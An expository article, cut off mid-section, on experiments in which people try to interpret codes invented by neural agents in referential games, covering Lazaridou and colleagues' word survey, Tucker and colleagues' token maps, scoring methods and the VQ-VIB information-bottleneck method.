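# Human studies of codes invented by neural agents

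## How a person is put in a trained agent's place

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks, usually called agents, learn to signal to each other without being given a language. Researchers set two or more agents a task that they can solve only by passing information, and the agents develop a code as they practise. The code may consist of numbered symbols, points in a mathematical space or drawings. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* described a game in which two players with a common interest settle on what their signals mean. A convention, in this sense, is a pairing of signal and meaning that works because the partners share it, though another pairing would have worked as well. Versions of the game with deep neural networks date from about 2016.

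Much of this work ultimately aims at communication with people. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) described the central problem of their programme as how to foster a language that carries over to new situations and new partners, especially people. A few experimenters have since tested this directly by replacing one trained agent in the game with a person.

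### The referential game

Most of these experiments use some form of the referential game. One player, the sender, sees a target and sends a message. The other, the receiver, uses the message to pick the target from several candidates, and the wrong candidates go by the name of distractors. The version that Lazaridou and colleagues used is about as simple as the game gets:

1. The program draws two photographs of different things at random and makes one of them the target.
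2. The sender receives both photographs, always with the target first, so it knows which one it has to convey.
3. The sender chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols are bare numbers.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and points to one.
5. If the receiver points to the target, both players earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

The photographs showed 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. Both networks began with random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does), so at first the sender's symbols had nothing to do with the pictures and the receiver guessed. A reinforcement-learning rule then adjusted the weights to make rewarded choices more likely. The pair minimizes −E[R], where the reward R is 1 if the receiver chooses the target and 0 if it does not. Only this reward guides the code, and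 nobody tells the sender that a picture shows a cat or that cats should have a symbol. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, write that in such games generally, the messages start out meaningless and acquire meaning only through repeated trials.

After 50,000 training games, the pairs of agents won 99 or 100% of their test games. One design of sender used 58 of the 100 symbols it was offered, while another used only two and still won 99% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues describe those two symbols as a noisy division into living and non-living things, but a strict division could not have won so often, because in many games both pictures would have fallen on the same side. The sender saw both pictures, so the symbols presumably marked some comparison between them. A person who read the symbols as "alive" and "not alive"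 would have been roughly right about their meaning but would still have lost many games.

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of the game. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, sorted the variants by what the sender sees (all the candidates or only the target), how long a message may be, whether the receiver can ask questions, and whether it picks the target from a set or reconstructs it. In some variants the two players also see the object from different viewpoints. The number of distractors matters most for interpreting the results because it determines the chance level, the success rate of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of candidates. The chance level is 50% with one distractor, and less than 1% in a version by Havrylov and Titov with 127 distractors and messages of up to 14 symbols.

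### Where a person can enter

The receiver is the easiest agent to replace with a person. The trained sender works as before, and the person sees its message and picks one of the candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in an online survey, replacing each symbol with an English word, and people chose the right one of two pictures 68% of the time.

Putting a person in the sender's place is more awkward, because the receiver accepts only the kind of message it was trained on, and the person needs a way to produce such messages. Boldt and Mortensen describe two solutions. Tucker and colleagues built a system to translate English into the space that contains the agents' tokens (the units of their vocabulary), while Li and colleagues had people choose a token from a labelled map.

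A person can also take the agent's place as a learner, who guesses, finds out whether the guess was right and tries again. In *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage* (2020), Baroni expects people to be "willing and able to make an effort" with a minimally sensible machine language, much as they do with small children or with the first words of a foreign language, but he reports no experiment that tests this.

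Readers, senders and learners all face a code that training has already fixed. The remaining option is to include the person while the code can still change, so that human and machine shape it together. Lazaridou and colleagues saw benefits in involving people from the beginning but thought it would scale badly, since someone has to act at every step. Their own networks coordinated almost perfectly after 10,000 training games, and few volunteers would play that many.

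### Why nobody can read an arbitrary code cold

If a code gives each of ten symbols its own meaning out of ten, the first symbol can take any of the ten meanings, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, which makes 10! = 3,628,800 possible codes. In general there are K! codes for K symbols and K meanings, and every one of them earns a perfect score. If a sender and receiver who never fail both swap the same two symbols, one in sending and the other in reading, every round ends as it did before. The reward depends only on whether the two players agree, so it is the same for all of these codes. The random starting weights and chance in the early rounds decide which code a given pair ends up with.

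A person sees symbol 7 and has to say what it means. Of the K! possible codes for K meanings, (K−1)! give symbol 7 any particular meaning, which is one in K. Every guess is therefore equally likely to be right, and with ten meanings the person is right 10% of the time, whatever their method. Someone who guessed every entry in the dictionary would get one right on average, whatever the dictionary's size. A second network, trained separately with its own partner, would do no better at reading the code.

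Seeing examples quickly reduces the number of possible codes. With ten symbols and ten meanings, one observed pairing leaves 9! = 362,880 possible codes, and nine pairings determine the tenth. Structure in the code reduces the number further. Suppose nine meanings combine three colours with three shapes, and each two-symbol message uses one position for colour and the other for shape. Only 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 codes fit that description, compared with 362,880 without it. But a person who knows that the code has this structure and has seen no examples is still at chance, because all 72 codes remain equally likely.

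Real codes are usually messier than this. The agents don't have to use one symbol for each meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues mention a game theory result that signalling games of this kind have some stable outcomes with a precise language, some with a vague one and some with no language at all. Even a structured code may have a structure that no human would think of. For example, Baroni imagines one that combines two words by interleaving their symbols.

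Whenever people beat chance, the experimenter has given them something that the bare game lacks. It may be a familiar word attached to each symbol, as in the 68% survey, or a spatial layout in which an unknown token lies near others whose meanings the person knows. If the agents draw, a sketch may look like its target. Feedback after each guess lets a person build up the dictionary entry by entry, and negotiation lets the two sides arrive at a dictionary that neither had at the start. Words, layouts and resemblances can help on the first guess, but feedback and negotiation take time, so the number of rounds needed becomes part of the result.

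### Scoring a guess

Accuracies from games with different numbers of candidates are hard to compare as they stand. A common remedy is to rescale them:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The score is 0 for guessing, 1 for perfect play, and negative when people systematically misread a code. The 68% with two candidates becomes (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. In a study of agents that draw, people found the target among ten candidates 38.3% of the time, which becomes (0.383 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.31. The gap between the two results falls from about 0.30 in raw accuracy to about 0.05 in score.

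If people know the answer in some share of rounds and guess blindly in the rest, the score equals the share they know. But people often know only part of the answer. In a game where half of all things are alive, a person who can tell from a message only whether the target is alive wins 75% of rounds with two candidates, for a score of 0.50. With ten candidates, the same person wins about 20%, for a score of 0.11. The corrected score is more than four times as high in the smaller game, even though the person understands the message equally well in both. The similar scores of 0.36 and 0.31 are therefore weak evidence that people read the two codes equally well.

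The choice of distractors is also a problem, because chance level depends only on how many there are, not on what they are. Denamganaï and Walker report a 2018 experiment in which Lazaridou and co-workers picked distractors that tend to occur alongside the target in the real world, so a goat appeared with sheep and cows more often than with a bike or an eggplant. This made the game significantly harder for the networks. A person who can only tell living from non-living things would score 1 when choosing between a goat and a bike, and 0 when choosing between a goat and a sheep, though chance is 50% both times.

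An average can also hide that some messages in a code are easier to understand than others. An accuracy of 68% with two candidates could mean that every message is somewhat suggestive, but it could equally mean that everybody understands the same 36% of the messages and guesses at the rest, which would matter a good deal to anyone relying on one of those.

### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar agents

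Researchers call a test zero-shot when the player has had no practice with whatever is new in it. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tests on unseen inputs, such as a blue square for agents that have seen only blue circles and red squares, from tests with unseen partners, in which agents that never trained together have to communicate. A person paired with a trained agent without any practice is an unseen partner, and the code is also new to that person. After an hour of practice with feedback, the same person can still take a zero-shot test on new items, but no longer on the code. A report of "zero-shot" human accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the participants had seen beforehand.

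Agents mostly face an easier test, because in self-play they are tested with the same partners they trained with. Lazaridou and Baroni, in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), say that such tests measure "how well they overfit their interlocutors". They cite work by Carroll and colleagues, in which people cooperated, without words, with machines that had trained among themselves. The machines had developed such idiosyncratic conventions that their skill did not transfer easily to human partners. Lazaridou and Baroni expected the same to happen with invented languages. A near-perfect self-play score, like the 99% with two symbols, shows that two networks agree, but not whether anyone else could communicate with them.

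For a claim about a training method, the sample size that matters is the number of separately trained agents, and recruiting more people does not increase it. Suppose 300 people each judge ten messages from one trained sender. If the 3,000 answers are independent, they are enough to estimate how readable that sender is to within about two percentage points. They provide almost no evidence about how readable a second sender would be after the same training from different random weights, because that sender may well use another code altogether.

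### How often researchers have tested people

Human tests of any kind are rare. Boldt and Mortensen surveyed about 240 papers on emergent communication and listed six under interaction with humans, or between 2% and 3%. They listed 46 under compositionality, the building of complex messages out of meaningful parts. The count of six is rough, since one of the papers concerns machine translation and the list omits the word survey by Lazaridou and colleagues. Boldt and Mortensen also sorted most papers by abstract, introduction and conclusion, spending about six minutes on each, so they could easily have missed a small human experiment deep inside a paper. Even if the true number were twice as high, the share would be only about 5%.

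Other reviewers have the same impression. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, found that most of the literature he examined uses only artificial agents, and he argued for bringing people in. Peters and colleagues, who reviewed 181 publications, called for "more analysis of actual human-agent interaction" and counted it among the field's critical priorities. Part of the reason is that studies with people are harder to conduct, as Boldt and Mortensen remark. Researchers can also pursue likeness to human language without involving people. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) tunes the game to an evaluation metric to produce artificial text that helps models learn human languages. That is a reasonable goal, but a code could meet it and still be unreadable to everyone who saw it. In 2026, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent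 Communication Interpretation* still describes the interpretability of these languages as a notable gap, and proposes an algorithm to spare researchers some of the manual analysis.

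## Guessing images from English words chosen by agents

Labeling an agent's symbol with an English word like "dolphin" helps people understand it only if the sender tends to use that symbol for dolphins, or for things that remind people of dolphins. Pilot experiments in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) suggested that agents can win a referential game with a code that does not match the meanings of natural language. Lazaridou and colleagues later tried a simple way of aligning the agents' code with natural language, then had people guess pictures from the resulting words.

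### Teaching the sender a hundred names

During training, the sender switched at random between two tasks. In about half of the rounds it played the game as before. In the rest it saw one picture and had to name the object, choosing from 100 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training pushed it towards the correct label. The vocabulary for the game also had 100 symbols, one for each label.

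The naming task and the game shared the sender's embedding layer. An existing image-recognition network turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and the embedding layer compressed these to 50. In the naming task, another layer turned the 50 numbers into a score for each label. In the game, the sender combined the target's 50 numbers with the distractor's and produced a score for each symbol. For the network to name cats correctly, the embedding layer has to give pictures of cats similar numbers that differ from those for cars. The game starts from the same numbers, so a code that follows these groupings should be easier to learn than one that groups pictures differently.

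This explains why symbols would correspond to kinds of objects, but not why they would match the right names. If the two tasks had entirely separate final layers, an agent could use symbol 12 for cats in the game and label 31 for cats in the naming task without doing worse at either. Exact matches would then stay near 1%. They were far more common, so the two tasks probably shared some of the final scoring too, although Lazaridou and colleagues mention only the embedding layer.

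Even with the naming task, the agents still reached full coordination after 10,000 rounds, about half of which were games. The sender used 88 of its 100 symbols, compared with 38 when a sender of the same design learned from the game alone.

The symbols also followed human categories more closely, which Lazaridou and colleagues measured by purity. They used 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons, and grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each one. Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. For example, if one symbol covers eight mammals and two vehicles, and another covers five weapons and five fruits, purity is (8 + 5) / 20 = 65%.

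Purity rose from 41% without the naming task to 70% with it. Part of the rise occurred because more symbols make smaller groups, which are purer by chance. When the researchers shuffled the symbols among the objects, purity was about 18% without the task and 33% with it. The margin over chance therefore grew from 23 to 37 points, an improvement about half as large as the raw increase.

In 632 of the test pairs, the target's correct name was among the 100 labels. The sender produced that label in 47% of them, compared with 1% by chance. In the other 53% it used a different word, yet its partner almost always picked the target. Some of those words may have been close, such as the name of a similar animal, but the game rewards only agreement, so the sender had no reason to prefer the usual name.

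### The survey

For the test with people, Lazaridou and colleagues trained the agents again, keeping the naming task but changing the pictures in the game. The new pictures came from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people had described regions in their own words. The researchers made 10,000 pairs of randomly chosen regions, each with a target and a distractor. The agents communicated perfectly after 15,000 rounds, and this time the sender used all 100 symbols.

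For each symbol, the researchers then drew three pairs at random in which the sender had used that symbol and the receiver had found the target. Two symbols had only two such pairs, so the total was 298. They replaced each symbol with its English label and put the pairs into a survey on CrowdFlower, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw two images and one word, and picked the image that seemed more related to the word. The researchers collected ten answers for each pair, or 2,980 in total.

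People picked the target 68% of the time. In a logistic regression that allowed for differences between raters and between words, the true target was strongly associated with the image people chose (z = 16.75, p < 0.0001). Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the result, but z also grows with the number of answers, so it is a poor measure of how well people understood the words.

The sender seldom had a fitting word available. Only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%) had any of the 100 words in the descriptions that people had written for ReferItGame. These easy cases can't account for the result, because even if every rater had got all 25 right, accuracy on the other 273 pairs would still be about 65%. The 8% may slightly undercount fitting words, since a description containing "puppy" would not match the label "dog", but most of the words were probably indirect at best.

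### Dolphins and fences

In one pair the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten raters chose the sea. In another it produced "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues call such links metonymic, meaning that a thing is named by something associated with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. They point out that such shifts are common in human languages.

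The sender may have chosen these words in a much simpler way. Photographs of dolphins tend to contain a lot of water, and photographs of fences often contain grass. A network that learned the names from photographs could easily give open sea numbers similar to those for dolphins, without representing any relation between an animal and its habitat. People pick the same image because they know where dolphins live. The sender and people will often match a word to the same image when an object's usual surroundings take up much of the picture. They are less likely to do so if the sender relies on a shade of green or a texture that people would not connect with the word.

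An indirect word also works better with two candidate pictures than with ten. "Dolphin" is a good clue to a picture of the sea when the only other picture shows a wall, but it would be a poor clue among ten pictures if four showed water.

### What the 68% measures

The participants read English words, so the survey shows that the sender's choice of word carried some information for people, but not that anyone could interpret the symbols themselves. No participants tried to guess images from the unlabelled codes in the same paper.

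Lazaridou and colleagues kept only pairs that the trained receiver had solved, which may have removed some confusing messages and raised the score. The effect is probably small, since the agents hardly ever failed by then. A larger concern may be that every symbol contributed about three pairs, however often the sender used it. At least two symbols were too rare to supply three successful examples, but they counted almost as much as the most common ones. The 68% is therefore roughly an average over the vocabulary. A person who played with this sender would see the common symbols more often, and might do better or worse.

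The study also had no condition in which people saw the same pairs with randomly reassigned words. This would have measured whether people score above 50% even when the words are uninformative. The program picks the target at random, so guessing should give 50%, but taking equal numbers of pairs for each symbol could overrepresent unusual targets. People who tend to click on the odder image would then score above 50% with any word. Swapping words only within a category, such as replacing "dolphin" with "whale", would have shown whether people needed the exact word or only its general category.

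Lazaridou and colleagues call their result "far from perfect" but conclude that the naming task gives some grounding for communication with people. They also suggest that a noisy common ground might be enough for basic communication if both sides are flexible. The survey supports the conclusion about grounding, but it provides evidence about flexibility only on the human side, because the sender was fixed before the survey began and could not respond to the raters.

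### Whether the game helps people understand

The survey doesn't show how much the game contributed to the 68%. A sender trained only to name pictures might have done just as well with people. Later experiments with human guessers differ too much from the survey to count as replications, but some make this comparison.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used English sentences instead of single words. The pictures were synthetic scenes with two characters, Mike and Jenny, and human-written captions replaced the 100 labels. People chose between two similar scenes, and the team collected 400 answers for each speaker (the paper's term for the sender).

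| How the speaker learned | Accuracy with the listener trained alongside it | Accuracy with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77–78% | 77–78% |
| Game and captions together | 90–94% | 69–71% |
| Captions first, game chooses among finished sentences | 83% | 86% |

Training a speaker on the game and captions together is the closest match to the earlier recipe. Compared with a speaker trained only on captions, this speaker did better with its own partner, but people scored 6 to 9 points lower with it. The sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so the gap is probably real, although the answers for the two kinds of speaker came from separate sessions. People scored at chance with a speaker trained only on the game.

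One speaker sometimes misused "tree" to mean the ground, which the 2020 paper classes as semantic drift, a shift in a word's meaning during training. The earlier paper had treated a similar use, "fence" for a patch of land, as encouraging. People still got 81% right with the speaker that misused "tree", so an occasional odd word need not do much damage. In another case, the speaker produced "Mike has a hat", which was good English and true of the target, but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so people could only guess. The trained listener still picked correctly, presumably because the speaker and listener had given the sentence a narrower meaning, such as that Mike has a yellow hat.

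The most successful speaker combined a captioning network, trained on human captions and then frozen, with a separate component trained through the game. For each target, the network produced 20 candidate sentences and the component selected which one to send. The game could therefore influence what the speaker mentioned without changing what the words meant. People guessed correctly 86% of the time with this speaker, and 87% of the time with human-written captions that a simple rule had picked for having few words in common with the captions of the other picture.

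Another remedy is to stop the partner from adapting. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), a captioning network practised the game with a frozen receiver, an existing network that matches text to images. Only the captioning network was learning, so the two could not develop private meanings together. People then found the target among ten similar photographs 36.2% of the time with the network's original captions and 47.6% of the time with its captions after practice. With the captions that came with the photographs, they found it 42.8% of the time, but those were web texts that often made little sense away from their original page, so the network did not necessarily write better than a person who was trying to help. Its captions could also work while being wrong. One wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but its mention of a pink nose was enough for the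 reader to find the image.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, instead had their speaker practise with a growing collection of listeners, so that a private code shared with any one of them would be of little use. The speaker also learned from 5,000 human captions. In tests with 45 students and ten images per game, it did better than speakers from earlier methods and came closest to the accuracy of two people playing together. The students never played consecutive games with the same agent, so they had little chance to learn that a particular speaker called cats "onions", and their scores reflect how well they understood the words without practice. One of the earlier methods was seeded iterated learning, in which new agents repeatedly learn by imitating older ones. Brandizzi later pointed out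 that a study comparing seeded iterated learning with a rival method had included no human evaluation.

All of these agents used existing English words. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that already knew English but had no training in the game, to invent a concise language for a set of images. Fifteen people then tried to find the right flag among ten. They succeeded 85% of the time with ordinary descriptions of up to five words and 43% with a single word of the invented language, where chance is 10%. The invented words were often partly recognizable. For another set of flags, the model coined "Stripecross" for a diagonal black stripe on red, which gives an English speaker a good idea of the design. Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from using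 fewer words. When two copies of GPT-4o played together, cutting ordinary descriptions of flags from five words to one lowered accuracy from 94% to 78%.

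## Interpreting an unlabelled token from its neighbours

People can sometimes work out what an unlabelled token means if they know what the tokens near it mean. In most emergent codes, however, all tokens are equally far apart. Agents usually send each token as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so the distance between any two tokens is √2. Someone who knows the meanings of eight tokens out of ten and then sees a ninth can tell only that it has one of the two remaining meanings, and will guess right half the time.

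Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, replaced one-hot vectors with prototype tokens, a finite set of vectors whose positions the agents learn. They took the idea from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and often place words with related meanings close together. Agents could instead send any vector. Such continuous messages can carry the most information but lack properties that people can interpret, according to *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). With a finite set, a researcher can at least list every token and find out what the sender uses it for.

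### How the agents learn where to put a token

The version that people later saw had ten tokens, each consisting of two numbers, so that a token is a point on a flat map. A round goes like this:

1. The sender's network receives a picture, O, and gives each token i a probability πᵢ.
2. The program adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability and selects the token with the largest sum. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the program select each token exactly as often as its probability implies. A token with probability 0.9 wins in 90% of rounds.
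3. The program writes the choice as a one-hot vector d and multiplies it by the token matrix T, which has one row per token. As d contains a single 1, the product t = d × T is simply the chosen token's row, for example (0.25, 0.30).
4. The channel adds random noise to both numbers.
5. The receiver gets the noisy point and two images, and picks one image.

Selecting the largest sum is an all-or-nothing step, so a slight change in the network's weights during training usually leaves the choice the same and doesn't show which changes would help. The Gumbel-softmax method solves this by having the sender transmit the real choice but using a smooth blend of all the tokens to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training also adjusts the rows of T, so the agents learn where each token should lie as well as when to use it.

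Tucker and colleagues kept every coordinate between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the agents could have moved their tokens so far apart that the noise no longer mattered.

### Why related tokens end up together

The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The agents earned a reward of 1 if the receiver picked the target, 0.75 if it picked the wrong image but both images showed animals or both showed vehicles (a dog instead of a cat, for example), and 0 if it mistook an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal.

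A simplified example shows how this affects the layout. Suppose that four tokens, for cat, dog, car and truck, lie on a line of length 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2. Every pair of classes is equally likely to come up, and the receiver picks the image whose token is nearer to the noisy message. If the two tokens are a distance D apart, it errs with probability Φ(−D/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 40% for tokens 0.1 apart, 20% for tokens a third apart, and 0.6% for tokens at opposite ends. The average rewards are then:

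| Positions on the line | Reward of 0.75 for errors within a group | Reward of 0 for every error |
|---|---|---|
| cat 0, car 0.33, dog 0.67, truck 1 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| cat 0, dog 0.33, car 0.67, truck 1 | 0.932 | 0.882 |
| cat 0, dog 0.1, car 0.9, truck 1 | 0.958 | 0.857 |
| cat and dog both 0, car and truck both 1 | 0.954 | 0.829 |

When all errors are equally bad, even spacing is best, and it makes no difference whether the cat's neighbour is a dog or a car. When errors within a group are less serious than errors between groups, the best of these layouts has two tight clusters. Keeping the tokens in a cluster a little apart is still slightly better than putting them in exactly the same place, because the receiver can then sometimes tell a cat from a dog.

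Noise is essential here, because a receiver that gets every message exactly can distinguish tokens however close they are, and so gains nothing from any particular layout. Tucker and colleagues saw this effect in a navigation task in which a sender directed a receiver to one of nine landmarks arranged in three clusters. The reward fell with the receiver's distance from the target, so confusing two neighbouring landmarks lowered it only slightly. With nine numbers per message and no noise, learned tokens and one-hot tokens did equally well (median rewards of −65 and −66). With heavy noise, the learned tokens formed three clusters that matched the landmarks, and the agents scored −100 with them and −132 with one-hot tokens.

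Success at picking the target doesn't produce such an arrangement by itself. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) analysed the ordinary referential game, with randomly drawn distractors and no partial credit. They proved that, for an ideal receiver, the best achievable score depends only on how often the sender uses each message. With one distractor, the sender has to minimize the sum of P(m)² over all messages m, where P(m) is the share of inputs that get message m. A sender with two messages could therefore use one for cats and trucks and the other for dogs and ships, and do as well as one that separated animals from vehicles. They also showed that, even when the receiver treats nearby messages similarly, the best sender for it may give nearby messages to unrelated things.

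Trained agents show somewhat more structure than this theory predicts. In an experiment with pictures of simple shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues found that when agents had to pick out a target, inputs with the same message varied about 18% less than they would have if the messages had been shuffled. The figure was 48% for agents that had to reconstruct the target, a task in which a close guess scores better than a distant one. Their test of whether neighbouring messages had similar meanings was inconclusive. So networks may produce a little structure without being rewarded for it, but the clean split between animals and vehicles very probably came from the reward.

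### The test with people

For the human test, Tucker and colleagues trained five pairs of agents from scratch on all ten classes. They also trained the sender directly to use a different token for each class, because agents often fail to find a working code in such games. This training gave the agents the division of the pictures into cats, trucks and so on, so they chose only where each token would lie on the map.

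The researchers then ran each sender 1,000 times and noted the token it used most often for each class. From the resulting ten-entry dictionary, they removed one animal and one vehicle. Participants had never seen those two tokens paired with their class names, so the test was zero-shot for them, though the agents had trained on both classes.

Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The instructions in the supplement to *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* describe a "communication map" with eight blue dots, each labelled with the type of image it refers to, and an unlabelled red dot that represents the message. Below the map were two photographs, one from each of the two image types not labelled on the map, and the worker chose the one that the red dot more likely referred to. Each task took 59 seconds on average and paid $0.03,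 or about $1.84 an hour.

After discarding answers that took an extremely short or long time, the researchers had 2,093 answers from 253 workers. Each worker belonged to one of six groups. Five groups saw the maps of the five trained senders. The sixth saw a map made without a game, by reducing a language model's embeddings of the English class names to two dimensions.

| Map | Answers | Workers | Correct |
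|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sender 1 | 294 | 36 | 49% |
| Trained sender 2 | 301 | 47 | 76% |
| Trained sender 3 | 296 | 39 | 70% |
| Trained sender 4 | 300 | 38 | 79% |
| Trained sender 5 | 305 | 38 | 74% |
| Language model | 597 | 55 | 66% |

The average for the five senders is 70%, or 0.40 after correcting for chance. The standard error of 5 percentage points reflects the variation between senders. With only five senders, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 55% to 84%, but it excludes the 50% expected by chance. People could therefore get some information from an unlabelled token. Tucker and colleagues believe they were the first to show this.

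There is no clear evidence that the agents' maps were easier to read than the language model's. The difference of 4 points has a p-value of 0.073, which is probably too low because the test treats all answers as independent, although the average worker gave about eight. There was also only one language-model map.

Sender 1 had trained badly, with low rewards and no separation between animals and vehicles. Without it, the other four senders averaged 75%, and the difference from the language model becomes highly significant (p < 0.0001). Excluding it is reasonable for judging how well people read successful maps, since anyone who wanted to use such a code could notice a failed training run beforehand and start again. But the 70% average for all five senders is safer to quote, because the method failed once in five runs and the researchers reported the smaller comparison only after seeing that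 sender 1 was the outlier.

### One trial, step by step

The following map uses positions that Tucker and colleagues wrote by hand for another experiment, in which agents had to interpret people's descriptions. Participants in the human test didn't see this map, but it has the same kind of clusters. I left out one of its three coordinates to make it two-dimensional.

Suppose the missing classes are dog and ship. The worker sees three labelled vehicles on the right: plane at (0.90, 0.35), car at (0.90, 0.45) and truck at (0.90, 0.55). Five labelled animals are on the left: bird at (0.05, 0.20), cat at (0.05, 0.30), deer at (0.05, 0.40), frog at (0.25, 0.20) and horse at (0.25, 0.40). The red dot appears at (0.25, 0.30), and the photographs show a dog and a ship.

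The nearest labelled dots are frog and horse, each 0.10 away. The nearest vehicle is the plane, 0.65 away. The worker concludes that the red dot stands for an animal and picks the photograph of a dog over the one of a ship.

The worker doesn't need to know how the sender represents dogs. If the photograph had shown a rabbit or a whale, the same reasoning would have led to the same choice.

### Why a cat and a dog would be a harder test

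Every trial in the study paired an animal with a vehicle, so people could answer correctly just by seeing which cluster the red dot belonged to. The reward had produced that division in the map. The result for sender 1 suggests that people relied on the clusters, since they scored at chance on that map, the only one where animals and vehicles had not separated.

It is a little surprising that people didn't do better on the other maps. Someone who saw two clear clusters and paid attention should have been right nearly every time, yet 75% correct is a chance-corrected score of only 0.50. Some workers may not have understood the map, and the photographs were so small that people describing them in another task mistook a horse for an ostrich. Some tokens may have been between the clusters or on the wrong side. The study used only four of the 24 possible animal-vehicle combinations, so one badly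 placed token could have lowered a sender's score a lot.

A test with a cat and a dog would show whether people can learn anything from a token's position within its cluster. On the hand-written map, the red dot for "dog" would lie between frog and horse, and the one for "cat" between bird and deer. A worker might reason that a dog is more like a horse than a cat is, but would be right only by luck, because Tucker and colleagues designed those positions just to separate the two groups.

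The reward did hardly more to make the trained agents arrange the animals sensibly. Confusing any two animals carried the same penalty of 0.25, so swapping "cat" and "frog" on the map would not affect the reward. The same is true of any two vehicles, which makes 6! × 4! = 17,280 equally good maps. Cats and dogs might still end up close together because the image-recognition network that processed the photographs represents them similarly. If people scored well above 50% on such pairs, that would be evidence that the map contained finer distinctions than the reward had produced.

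If people scored 50% on pairs of two animals or two vehicles, the map would have shown them only whether something was an animal or a vehicle. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, 24 combine an animal with a vehicle and 21 do not. People who were right 70% of the time on the mixed pairs and guessed on the rest would average (24 × 0.70 + 21 × 0.50) / 45, or about 61%, in a game with randomly chosen classes.

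## Reading tokens trained to trade detail against simplicity

In the map experiment, ten tokens stood for ten classes because the researchers had trained the sender to use them that way. A sender that is free to choose could have a token for every breed of dog, or one token for all animals. A more detailed code conveys more with each message, so it is less likely to leave out what a person needs to know, but it gives them more tokens to learn or look up. People switch easily between levels of detail. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a birdwatcher who talks about sparrows and goldfinches with other experts, and about red and yellow birds with a six-year-old.

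Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB) is a training method that lets a researcher adjust how detailed agents' codes are. Tucker, Levy and colleagues proposed it in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022) to bring the codes closer to human languages.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a theory of how to compress something while keeping what matters about it. Applied to communication, it balances two quantities, complexity and informativeness. Complexity is the mutual information between the inputs x and the messages c:

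I(x; c) = Σ p(x) S(c|x) log₂ [S(c|x) / S(c)]

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs, S(c|x) is the probability that the sender uses message c for x, S(c) is how often the sender uses c overall, and the sum runs over all inputs and messages. The complexity is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the messages. If four colours are equally common and each has its own token, the complexity is 2 bits. It is 1 bit if two tokens cover two colours each, and 0 if one token covers all four.

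Informativeness is how well the receiver's idea of the input matches the sender's. The theory treats both ideas as probability distributions, since a sender may be unsure of the exact shade it saw. It measures the mismatch between them with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. An ideal sender and receiver minimize the complexity plus β times the average mismatch. If β is 1 or less, the best code conveys nothing about the input. As β grows, more detail becomes worth the added complexity.

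In 2018, Zaslavsky and co-workers found that the colour words of many human languages are nearly as informative as their complexity allows. Tucker and colleagues therefore expected pressure to be both informative and simple to make artificial codes more human-like.

### From a colour to a token

VQ-VIB uses a codebook, a list of K vectors that serve as tokens. Like the prototype tokens on the map, they have positions that the agents learn. In a game with colours, a round goes like this:

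1. The sender's network (the encoder) receives a colour x, described by three numbers, and produces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution.
2. The program draws a random vector z from this distribution.
3. The program finds the codebook vector nearest to z. This vector is the message c.
4. A decoder network tries to reconstruct the original colour from c alone. Its answer is x̂.
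5. The receiver gets c and two colours, and picks one.

On the earlier map, the noise came after the sender had chosen a token, so the receiver saw a slightly displaced point. In VQ-VIB the noise comes before the choice, so the receiver always gets an exact token, but the sender sometimes picks a neighbour of the one it would normally use. As on the map, the noise pushes the agents to put tokens with similar meanings close together.

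### How the penalty merges tokens

Training adjusts the networks and the codebook to maximize

λ_U E[U] − λ_I E[‖x − x̂‖²] − λ_C E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))]

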